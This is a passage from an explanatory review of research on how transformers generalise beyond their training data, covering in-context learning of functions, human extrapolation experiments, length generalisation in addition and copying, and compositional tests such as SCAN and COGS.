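Researchers also tested whether transformers prefer simple functions, using sums of waves with different frequencies. When every frequency was equally common in training, the model showed no preference. When either low or high frequencies were more common, its predictions favoured the more common ones until the examples in the prompt showed otherwise. In these experiments, the preferences the model applied to a prompt came from its training data.

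It is less clear whether large language models also behave like Bayesian learners. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to them. But *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study in which language models broke a rule that Bayesian learners obey: when the order of the examples carries no information, a learner's expected forecast after one more example must equal its current forecast. Even where the account holds, *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the training tasks determine how much weight the model gives its prior relative to the examples in the prompt, and that users cannot directly adjust that balance.

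### How the press read the study

In November 2023, Business Insider reported that the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything humans can, seemed to have "suffered a major blow". According to the article, transformers are not so good at tasks that go even remotely beyond their training data. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote that the scale of the training data had given some people the illusion that transformers generalise beyond it. Jim Fan of Nvidia asked why anyone was surprised, since training data always have to cover the test cases. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton was glad that people were accepting the limits of large language models, but said the paper wasn't about them.

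Narayanan's remark matters most for interpreting the study. The network had not been trained on any text, and it was tiny even by the standards of the time (the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had more than 100 million parameters). It also had to answer in a single forward pass. A language model given the same four points could write down the differences between successive values, or use code to try out formulas, before answering. The experiment therefore tests what training on two particular families of functions produces, and provides little evidence about deployed systems.

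The article's claim is also too strong for the small models themselves. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer that fitted linear functions far from any in its training data. Another, trained on functions computed by neural networks, could also fit linear functions.

Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded only that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training data than on inductive biases that produce general abilities. They tried to make their setup more like a language model by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but could not reduce the training loss much. They also noted that it is unclear what would count as a family of tasks, or a combination of two families, in natural language.

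### How varied the training tasks must be

Fan's remark leaves open how much of the space of tasks the training data must cover. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using linear functions of eight numbers with some random noise in the outputs. They trained a transformer only on a fixed list of M functions and compared it with two other methods.

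The first is the ideal Bayesian learner for the list. It estimates the weights as an average of the sets of weights on the list, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴹ⁾, with more influence for those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ·w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) · Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and the pᵢ add up to 1. The second method, ridge regression, ignores the list and fits any linear function, with a mild preference for small weights:

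ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y hold the example inputs and outputs. The first method is the best possible on functions from the list, and the second is the best possible on functions drawn afresh from the bell-shaped distribution that had produced the list.

With up to about 64 functions in training, the transformer behaved like the first method and did badly on new functions. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, further training on the same list made the transformer more like the first method. Above it, further training made the transformer more like ridge regression, although the first method would have given a lower training loss. So with enough variety in its training functions, the transformer departed from the Bayesian ideal for its training data and did better on new functions as a result.

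The threshold roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32. This increase is modest compared with the number of functions needed to cover the whole space, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment and followed the models through training. Models trained on between 128 and 2,048 functions first learned to handle new functions, then lost that ability as they fitted those functions more closely. Conclusions about whether a model generalises can therefore depend on when training stops.

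In both studies, the new functions came from the same distribution as the list, so they were scattered among the training functions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the space of functions out of training. The weights of a linear function of ten numbers can be pictured as an arrow in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues used arrows of length 1 and trained each transformer only on arrows within an angle φ of a fixed direction. Training covers every direction when φ is 180°, but only a narrow cone when φ is 15°. They then tested the models on arrows in all directions.

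When φ was below about 120°, the models did well only on directions inside the training region. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all directions, including those almost opposite the region's centre. With noisy outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°. The threshold did not depend on the number of layers or, more surprisingly, on the number of dimensions. Widening the region helped only if the wider region contained enough distinct training functions.

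These results limit the Bayesian account of in-context learning. An ideal Bayesian learner would never estimate an arrow outside the training region, because its prior gives such arrows zero probability. Yet once φ reached 45°, the transformers did better than this learner on arrows at the far side of the space. The learner would also fail on sums of lines and waves, but that doesn't prove that every transformer must.

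But a threshold of 120° means that the training examples must cover most of the possible directions. Directions within 120° of a fixed one make up 75 per cent of the total in three dimensions and about 94 per cent in ten. The models did extrapolate, since the untrained directions were up to 60° from the nearest training example, but only into the small part of the space that remained.

Goddard and colleagues also found thresholds with functions computed by small neural networks and with a yes-or-no classification task, but the test functions always had the same form as the training functions. They observe that the failures Yadlowsky and colleagues found occurred when the functions took a new form. They also cite Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), who found that transformers failed on linear functions whose weight vectors were at right angles to all those in training.

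An experiment by Panwar and colleagues comes closer to the problem of sums. Each function took ten numbers and added up ten terms such as x₁x₂ or x₃², each multiplied by a random weight. There are 55 possible terms and about 29 billion combinations of ten. Each transformer was trained on between 10 and 5,000 of these combinations. Those trained on few did badly on new combinations, but those trained on enough did as well on new combinations as on the ones from training. However, they did worse on their training combinations than models trained on fewer. So transformers can learn to add familiar terms in new combinations if training includes many different combinations, whereas the model that failed on lines plus waves had seen none.

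The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a transformer trained on diverse linear tasks makes almost no error on a task that has zero probability density in training. But the new task differs from the training tasks only in the weights of the function.

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) tests models on five families of curves, including a wave added to a trend. The models had trained on such sums, but the test curves had parameters, such as slopes, outside the training range. Models that predicted the curve directly underestimated the trends and often got the frequencies wrong. An alternative method avoided most of this error by starting from a similar known curve and applying a learned transformation. For a wave with a steeper trend, it can keep the wave and adjust only the trend.

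*Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports similar trouble with waves in models trained to write down the formula behind a set of data points. On inputs outside the training range, most of their failures were on trigonometric functions and complicated fractions. A likely reason is that the models first rescale their inputs. After rescaling, x² is still a simple quadratic, but sin(x) has a new frequency and a shift.

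### How people extrapolate

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people for decades. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) had 108 students learn how the amount of an unnamed substance affects a person's arousal. The students saw each amount as the length of a bar, predicted the arousal by setting the length of a second bar, and then saw the correct answer. Amounts could range from 0 to 100, but all 200 training trials used values between 30 and 70. The students then predicted arousal for new amounts over the whole scale, without feedback.

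Each student learned one of three functions: a straight line (y = 2.2x + 30), an exponential curve that rises and gradually flattens, or a parabola (y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12). The parabola is the hardest test of abstraction. Its training outputs ranged from 177 to 210, but the correct answer at x = 100 is about 2. A student who gave the answer for the most similar training example would say 177. One who extended a straight line from the edge of the training range, using the curve's slope there, would say about 77.

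The students' answers went well beyond the range they had learned and followed the general shape of each function, with some systematic errors. The number of distinct amounts they trained on (8, 20 or 50) made no difference. The model that best matched their answers was a hybrid that stores individual examples and extrapolates from them in a straight line. This would explain why people extrapolate lines well and curves less accurately.

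People differed most on the parabola. As *Function estimation* summarises the results, some followed the curve downwards, while others gave answers close to those for the nearest training examples, as if they had only memorised the examples. The difference appears to be stable, since it also predicts whether a person relies on rules or remembered examples when categorising things.

Even people who find a rule may not find the intended one. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, participants learned a V-shaped function, which fell as the input went from 80 to 100 and rose from 100 to 120. For inputs outside that range, some people extend the two arms of the V, but others are known to continue it as a zigzag, which also fits the training examples perfectly.

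*Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* reports that people tended to fall back on their prior beliefs about a relationship when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. But *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* found that polynomials of the true degree or higher best described people's answers in the test regions, which suggests they had learned more than a straight-line approximation.

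People extrapolate beyond their training examples in these tasks, but unevenly, and their errors show strong prior expectations. A direct comparison with Yadlowsky and colleagues' model is therefore unfair to the model, which was trained only on lines and waves. An adult has seen many trends and cycles, and quantities that combine the two, such as temperatures that vary with the seasons while the climate warms.

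Some researchers have tried to write down what people expect. *The Human Kernel* (2015) infers a kernel from people's extrapolations. A kernel is a formula for how strongly a function's values at two points should be related. These inferred kernels inspired new ones that can extrapolate on problems that are hard for standard kernel methods. *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021) describes a grammar of kernels that Eric Schulz and colleagues used. The grammar makes new kernels by adding and multiplying a few basic ones, including one for linear functions and one for repeating patterns. A learner that starts with this grammar already has "a line plus a repeating pattern" among its hypotheses, so it could answer 2.5 in the example above without ever having seen such a sum.

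## Training on short problems and testing on longer ones

Addition extends to longer numbers in only one way, by repeating the same procedure for more columns, whereas a partly seen curve may have several reasonable continuations. Researchers can therefore train a transformer on short addition problems and test it on longer ones, knowing both the right answers and how the test differs from training. They call success on the longer problems length generalisation.

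### Why the order of the digits matters

To add 57 and 68 by hand, you start on the right with 7 + 8 = 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so you write 2 and carry 1, which you write last. You therefore write the digits of the answer, 125, in the order 5, 2, 1.

A language model that answers an addition problem with "125" has to write the 1 before it has written anything about the other columns. That first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 57 + 42 = 99 but 57 + 43 = 100, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer.

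The difficulty disappears if the training data reverse all the numbers, so that the sum reads 75 + 86 = 521. Let aₖ and bₖ be the k-th digits of the reversed numbers and cₖ the carry into that column, with c₁ = 0. The k-th digit of the answer is then

sₖ = (aₖ + bₖ + cₖ) mod 10,

and cₖ₊₁ is 1 if aₖ + bₖ + cₖ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. Each step needs only two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. The model need not even write the carry down, because the previous column determines it. If that column's two digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there is none. If they add up to 9, there is a carry exactly when the digit written for that column is 0.

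Reversal makes the arithmetic local, but the model still has to find the right digits to add. In "75+86=521", each digit of the answer is 3 places after the matching digit of the second number and 6 places after the matching digit of the first. For n-digit numbers, these distances are n + 1 and 2n + 2, so with ten digits they grow to 11 and 22. A model that has learned the distances for short sums will use the wrong digits on longer ones. Much of the later research is about this problem.

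### From failure to long sums

In early work from 2022, Cem Anil and colleagues found that language models trained in the ordinary way on short problems failed on longer ones. A year later, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues showed that success on longer problems depends heavily on the positional encoding.

An absolute encoding gives every place in the sequence its own pattern of numbers, so a text longer than those in training contains patterns the model has never seen. Attention compares lists of numbers, and RoPE (rotary position embedding), which most leading language models use, rotates each list by an angle that grows with its token's position. The comparison then depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi instead lowers attention scores as distance increases. Kazemnejad and colleagues got the best results with no positional encoding. The network can still infer position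 because a token cannot attend to later ones. If the tenth token attends equally to itself and the nine before it, the first token receives a tenth of the attention, and the network can use that share to work out the tenth token's position.

Longer texts contain both unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar distances between tokens. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two by keeping the text at 256 tokens and varying only the distance. They trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on other delays. The models were accurate within the training range. Outside it, those with RoPE did worst and those with no positional encoding did best. Unfamiliar distances can therefore cause failures even when every position is familiar. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the range over which the models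 succeeded grew more slowly than the training range.

Another approach ensures that a longer text contains no unfamiliar positions. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, drew random numbers between 0 and 1 for each training text, sorted them, and used them as the tokens' positions. At test time they spaced the positions evenly over the same range, so the tokens in a longer text were closer together. On a copying task, a model trained this way was about 80 per cent accurate at twice the training length, while a model without positional encoding was only about 20 per cent accurate at one and a half times the training length. The models were small, and accuracy still fell as the texts grew.

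Other researchers added index hints, which put a marker before each digit so that the model can match digits by their letters. With these hints, 75 + 86 becomes "a7 b5 + a8 b6". *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, a 2024 paper by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, combined hints with reversed digits and found that success on longer sums varied with the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs on the same data could therefore learn different rules that both worked on short sums, much like rules A and B in Marcus's copying task.

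Also in 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues built the labels into the network by giving each digit an additional embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the digit's place within its number. The 7 in 57 and the 8 in 68, for example, receive the same embedding. With these embeddings, transformers could add numbers much longer than those in their training data.

### Which tasks should extend

Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a general explanation called the RASP-L conjecture. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The conjecture is that transformers tend to extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

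Xinting Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem in 2025, using C-RASP, the language of prefix counts. The theorem is about an idealised learner, described by Kraus and colleagues, that sees every input up to length n and chooses a transformer that fits them all, preferring simple ones. The transformer can use the distance between two positions but not their absolute places, and effects that depend on distance must vanish beyond some limit. If a C-RASP program solves the task, there is a length N₀ such that whenever n is greater than N₀, the learner also gets longer inputs right.

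C-RASP's good record in the comparison of seven theories suggests that the idealisation captures something about real training. C-RASP also explains why copying is harder than it looks. A model can copy a string without repetitions by finding the last token it wrote in the original and writing the one that follows. If the string contains repeated stretches, that token may appear in several places, so the method doesn't always determine which token to write next. No C-RASP program can copy every such string.

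The theorem does not give the value of N₀. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) reports that earlier work proved that, apart from shallow cases, no computable formula can give a sufficient training length for all C-RASP tasks. The paper therefore studies a weaker class of transformers, with fixed numerical precision and no positional encoding, which can still, for example, retrieve earlier symbols.

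### A few long examples or many short ones

A network might be trained to decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. No string shorter than 15 letters does, so a network trained only on such strings can fit them all by always answering no. At exactly 15 letters, only about 3 random strings in a million contain the whole alphabet. At 50 letters, about 60 per cent do. Training on modestly longer strings can therefore help more than adding a huge number of short ones.

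Henry and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their class of transformers, a letter's effect on the network's internal state cannot be undone, so the state moves through a chain of stages without returning to an earlier one. The chain's length is at most C. If two such networks give the same output for every string of up to C letters, they give the same output for all strings.

In practice, a network sees only a sample of the possible strings. Suppose it fits N random strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of s letters. With high probability, its error rate on strings of any greater length is at most

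ρB / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = P(X ≥ C).

B measures the complexity of the networks and the confidence required, and ρ is s/(s − 1). X is the number of forward moves in K letters if each letter causes a forward move with probability 1/s, the worst case.

With two letters and C = 20, a(20) is about one in a million, but a(40) is about 0.56. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 therefore improves the bound as much as using about 590,000 times as many strings. Beyond length 40, most strings are already informative, so adding more strings helps more than making them longer. Below length C, the bound gives no guarantee, however many strings there are.

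In experiments on three families of tasks, including the alphabet task, Henry and colleagues tested transformers on strings five times the training length. They kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, to match the theory's assumptions. Transformers trained on longer strings needed far fewer of them, as the theory predicts. But the formula cannot yet be used to calculate how long the strings must be for a real model, because its constants are far too large.

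### Whether written reasoning extends

Even with a chain of thought, a model has to find its place in the problem at each step. To update a running parity, for instance, it has to find the next bit, and the distance to that bit depends on the length of the string.

Kraus and colleagues designed a chain for parity that avoids the search. Given 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", alternating until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. The model only has to compare two counts. Small transformers trained with this format on lengths up to 30 stayed accurate at length 60, while those trained with an ordinary chain failed.

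Harder problems need two more techniques. The first places a unique marker, or signpost, beside each item in the input and repeats it in the chain whenever the item comes up. This generalises the index hints used for addition. The second records changes in values instead of the values themselves. If a variable starts at 0 and the chain records two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, its value must be 1. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the latest entry.

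With signposts alone, models tracking five cups generalised to problems 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. These results come from the best three of seven random seeds, chosen partly on their performance at the longer lengths, so they show what training can achieve rather than its usual outcome.

The same devices also helped language models without retraining. Kraus and colleagues gave three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, five worked examples of each task in the prompt. Signposts generally improved accuracy on the cups task and on evaluating logical formulas, especially for longer problems. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the instructions.

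Written reasoning can also make length generalisation worse. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained language models to decide whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models had to write a formal proof before answering, and others answered without one. The models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

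Whether writing proofs helped depended on the breadth and depth of the task. Two of the four sets of statements were broad and shallow, with many different statements of each size and fairly short proofs. On these, models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered at once. The other two sets were narrow, and one was also very deep, consisting of variations on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two), which can require extremely long proofs. On this set, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered at once scored up to 50 percentage points higher than one that wrote proofs.

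The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary errors overall, but on deep problems they often failed to reach an answer. The advantage of the models that answered directly is also weak evidence that they had learned logic, because a true-or-false answer can be right for the wrong reason. Tong and colleagues also found that correct answers sometimes came with invalid proofs.

They found a similar trade-off in a one-layer transformer that had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along one of many separate chains. When they increased the number of chains, accuracy on distances not seen in training fell quickly for the model that answered directly, but not for the model that listed the intermediate symbols. However, doubling the length of the chains required the direct model to be about twice as wide and the model that listed the symbols to be about four times as wide.

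All of these models learned from fixed, correct proofs, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models, which develop their own chains of reasoning. Other researchers have tested reasoning models on increasingly large puzzles.

### Using the same layers again

A looped transformer also gets around the fixed number of layers, by feeding its output back through the same block of layers as many times as the problem requires, for example once for each column of a sum. As with a chain of thought, longer problems get more steps, but the intermediate results stay inside the network. Because every round uses the same weights, the design assumes that every step follows the same rule. It also needs a way to decide when to stop, and errors from one round can grow in the next.

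*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) lays out two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. Finishing the multiplication then requires only moving values diagonally into the first column and carrying there, so each cell needs information only from its neighbours. A network with 321 parameters, applied repeatedly to every cell, learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and got every test product right at lengths up to 4,096 bits.

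A transformer with 6,625 parameters also learned to predict a single round perfectly on the same grid. But when it applied this rule repeatedly, its accuracy fell to zero on numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes this to attention, whose weights always add up to 1, so they spread differently over a larger grid. The result shows that a network can learn every step of a procedure in training and still be unable to carry out the whole procedure on longer numbers. It does not show that looped transformers fail in general, because it comes from a single-author preprint and the transformers were tiny and trained on single rounds.

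### Exact copying by frontier models

Leading language models still make mistakes in copying, which is simpler than any of these tasks. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models had to reproduce strings of 128 to 4,095 characters that used only two different symbols, or turn a list of 200 to 500 numbers into a Python list. All the inputs were well within the length the models can process.

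Every model failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and accuracy dropped on longer ones, often to well below 50 per cent. Under the strict scoring, one wrong symbol made the whole copy wrong. If each symbol had an independent 1-in-5,000 chance of error, a model would copy a 4,000-symbol string correctly only 45 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues also chose strings with many repeated stretches, used Gemini's low reasoning setting and switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen. The results therefore show a weakness under difficult conditions and do not measure the usual error rate for copying ordinary text.

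In another test, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen to copy strings of up to 1,000 symbols, each made by repeating a short block and flipping some symbols at random. The more intact repetitions a string had, the less often the models copied it correctly. The team suspects that the models combine counting to the right place with looking for a passage like the one they have just written. Counting becomes unreliable at unfamiliar lengths, and looking for a similar passage becomes unreliable when passages recur. Attention patterns in a small transformer that the team trained showed signs of both methods, but the team did not look inside the frontier models.

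A code interpreter would solve the problem if it could read the original text directly. If the model first had to type the string into its program, that would be the same copying task.

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy correctly by position. To make this method easier to learn, they gave each token a row and a column instead of a single position, with a new row starting at each line break. If the copy is on its own line, each symbol is in the same column as its original, or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. They used this scheme in language models with 1.4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. In most of these strings, one symbol was more common than the other. The table gives the percentage of perfect copies.

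| Type of string | Positional encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in fine-tuning | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same type as in fine-tuning | Rows and columns | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| New type, highly repetitive | RoPE | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New type, highly repetitive | Rows and columns | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

The change did not lower the models' scores on common-sense questions. In a separate experiment, a one-layer transformer with rows and columns was trained on strings of up to 100 symbols and then perfectly copied strings more than a thousand times that length.

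### How much of the structure the designer supplies

When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break with an asterisk, the original version lost most of its advantage, because the designers had specified where rows begin and the network could not learn this. A second version, which learns from the data how to assign rows and columns, still generalised to longer strings when the asterisk was used. A network can therefore learn part of the structure from training, although the designers still chose to use two dimensions.

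Wei's grid supplies much more than McLeish and colleagues' embeddings, which show which digits belong in the same column but leave the network to do the addition. The grid already contains the results of all the one-bit multiplications, and a further input indicates whether the value in each cell is odd or even. The network only has to learn to shift and carry.

People depend on layouts too. Schools teach children to write numbers in columns with the units aligned, and nobody expects a child to invent the method. The better test of generality is whether a learner can choose a suitable layout for a new kind of problem. Kraus and colleagues prompted language models with five examples of a layout, and the models could adopt it with no change to their weights, but the researchers had designed it.

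Random positions and longer training strings contain no information about the task, so success with them is better evidence that the network found the rule itself. But the gains are smaller: Shimizu and colleagues' models got about a fifth of strings wrong at twice the training length, while the networks that handled problems hundreds of times longer than those in training all had a layout made for the task.

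## New combinations of known parts

A new combination puts a familiar part in a place where the learner has never seen it, even if the whole is no longer than the training examples. For example, someone who has just learned the verb "to fax" can follow the instruction "fax it twice". Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, and since 2018 they have tested it mainly with small artificial languages.

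### Learning to jump twice

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that use only 13 words. Each command has a matching sequence of actions. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. In the best-known test, "jump" appears in training only as a one-word command, while other verbs appear in many longer commands, such as "walk twice". The network must then carry out "jump twice".

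The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tested scored above 99 per cent on commands held out at random from the whole set, but even the best got only about 1 per cent right on longer commands with "jump". Later studies found the same problem in transformers. Vegner and colleagues point out that even when Lake and Baroni withheld 98 per cent of the commands, each test command without a conjunction still occurred about eight times in training, inside longer commands, so the high score on random commands is less impressive than it looks.

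The failure resembles the one in Marcus's copying task. During training, "jump" appeared only as a complete command, so a rule that always answers it with a single JUMP fits the data as well as a rule that treats it as a verb. Only three other verbs (walk, run and look) behave the way "jump" should, which is weak evidence that verbs form a class. When Arkil Patel and colleagues added many more verbs to the training data in 2022, transformers came close to a perfect score on the same test.

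Another remedy is to give the network something like variables. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, extracted templates such as "_ around _ twice" from the training commands and replaced the words in the gaps with numbered slots. A transformer trained on the result got 47.8 per cent of the "jump" commands right. It got about 20 per cent right in a harder test, where it had to work out "jump around right" from commands that used "around" only with "left". Some errors arose because the templates sometimes treated "turn" like the other verbs, although "turn" adds no action of its own.

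A network can also pass a test of generalisation for the wrong reason. Vegner and colleagues cite work by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, who argue that a network can do well on SCAN with simple modelling tricks, without representing the commands systematically.

### Familiar words and familiar phrases

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, uses language closer to English. The network must translate each sentence into a logical notation that represents its meaning. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct output represents an eating event with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) reports that transformers scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of the kinds in the training data, but only 16 to 35 per cent on new combinations.

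The lower figures are averages over two kinds of test with very different results. Some tests put a familiar word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in the training data and then as an object in the test. Transformers handle many of these cases almost perfectly. Other tests put a familiar kind of phrase in a new role. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned", and transformers scored zero here. Several research teams concluded that transformers are inherently bad at recombining structures.

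Part of the problem was the notation in COGS, which numbers each thing in a sentence by the position of its word. In the training data, phrases with "on" or "in" came only in objects, late in the sentence, so they were never attached to a low number. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues inserted filler words and changed the word order so that these phrases also received other numbers, and accuracy rose from zero to 20.5 per cent. The other two structural tests in COGS are practically impossible for any network of this type because they require variable names that are missing from the training data.

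### Practising on changing grammars

Lake and Baroni returned to the question in 2023 with *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters but changed the tasks it was trained on, a method they called meta-learning for compositionality.

Training consists of many short episodes. At the start of each, a program makes up a new grammar, which sets which colour each nonsense word stands for and what a few function words do. The program uses this grammar to produce study examples and queries. The network receives the study examples with a query and has to answer with a sequence of colours. If the study examples show that "dax" means red, "zup" means yellow and "dax fep" means red red red, the right answer to "zup fep" is yellow yellow yellow.

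In the next episode "dax" may mean blue, so remembering its old meaning doesn't help. The network can succeed only by working out the meanings from the study examples and recombining them. The test grammars never occurred in training. Garg and colleagues used the same design with numerical functions instead of grammars.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of problem, with 14 study examples. People gave the answer required by the rules on about 81 per cent of the queries, and the network on about 82 per cent. The two also made similar mistakes, such as translating word by word and ignoring what a function word does, partly because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed mistakes of this kind into the network's training answers.

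They then applied the method to SCAN and COGS, creating episodes by shuffling the meanings of words in the original training data. Error rates fell below 1 per cent on the "jump" test and on the COGS tests with familiar words in new roles. The network got everything wrong on SCAN commands with longer outputs than in training and on the structural tests in COGS.

The network is therefore trained on the same skill that the test measures. Every episode rewards it for recombining words whose meanings it has just seen, and it failed at kinds of recombination that were not in its episodes. The experiment refutes the claim that a standard transformer cannot recombine words systematically, but it does not show that ordinary training on text would produce this ability. People also get practice, since children constantly meet new words and use them in new sentences, but the people in the experiment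 had not practised on thousands of grammars of coloured circles as the network had.

Ordinary text may provide some of the same practice. Stephanie Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers learn better from examples in the prompt if their training data have certain features of natural language, including items that come in bursts, many rare items, and words with more than one meaning. In such data, as in the changing grammars, the surrounding text is often a better guide to an item than what the network has already learned about it.

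### The variety of structures in the training data

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, September 2026) offered another explanation for the structural failures. COGS contains about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name ("Alice"), an article with a noun ("a cat"), and a noun with a prepositional phrase ("a cat on a mat"). The paper defines type diversity as the number of ways to build a phrase of a given type. Allowing "a cat that slept" increases it, but replacing "cat" with "mouse" does not.

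Moisio and colleagues added new structures to the training data one at a time and tested small transformers on prepositional phrases in subjects, which never appeared in training. The table gives the average accuracy over 12 random starts. Each row includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training data | Example of what is new | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original structures, 60 per cent more sentences | – | 1.7 |
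| + participle phrases in subjects | A dog eating a bone saw a cat | 6.2 |
| + participle phrases in objects | … saw a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8 |
| + adjectives | a big dog | 26.0 |
| + relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4 |
| + plurals | dogs | 69.3 |
| + verb tenses | will walk | 73.3 |
| + two invented noun-phrase structures | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4 |

The first row rules out the amount of data as an explanation. Its extra sentences reuse the original structures with different words, and accuracy without them was 2.1 per cent. Adding verb tenses does not make the noun phrases more varied, and the small rise in accuracy that followed is well within the variation between runs.

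Participle phrases in objects helped more than participle phrases in subjects, even though the test concerns subjects. This is probably because prepositional phrases appeared only in objects. When both kinds of phrase appear there, the training data contains evidence that they belong to the same class, and it already includes participle phrases in subjects.

Moisio and colleagues also made 120 versions of SCAN with different numbers of verbs and sentence structures. When the training data had few other items of the same type, accuracy on a new word or structure was about 0 to 3 per cent. With many, it was 60 to 90 per cent, and new structures were no harder than new words. But when the training data already contained 90 extra verbs, adding 90 ways of building verb phrases lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93 to 76 per cent. The datasets were all about the same size, so more variety meant fewer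 examples of each item.

Their results also cast doubt on a common measure of difficulty, the distance between the test data and the training data. Daniel Keysers and colleagues had found in 2020 that accuracy falls as the combinations in the test data become less like those in the training data. In the new SCAN experiments, accuracy rose as structures were added to the training data, even though each addition made the data less like the unchanged test set. Distance alone is therefore not enough to predict failure, which also depends on how much evidence the training data give for the general rule.

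Some researchers think the original COGS test was unfair. Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training data should show each operation applied to every kind of input it will have in the test. By that standard, it is unfair to test a network on prepositional phrases in subjects if it has never seen one there. Moisio and colleagues reply that people understand sentences whose subjects have a structure new to them. Their results partly support both sides. When the training data had only three ways to build a noun phrase, it was reasonable to conclude that prepositional phrases belong only in objects, but when it had more, the networks learned the wider rule without ever seeing the test structure.

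Moisio and colleagues say their results do not show that transformers would reach perfect or human-level performance with enough variety, since accuracy usually levels off below 100 per cent. On SLOG, a set of harder structural tests, changes to the data raised average accuracy only from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent. For relative clauses in subjects, the additional noun phrases raised accuracy from zero to 1.8 per cent. The team expects ordinary text to be varied enough to remove most of the gap in performance between new words and new structures, but it did not train models on such text.

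### New combinations in a chain of thought

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and fails as the test moves away from them. They trained models from scratch in an artificial environment, DataAlchemy, to test whether models can handle new combinations by writing out the steps, each of which involves only one familiar operation.

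They support this with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B·Δ + B·√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

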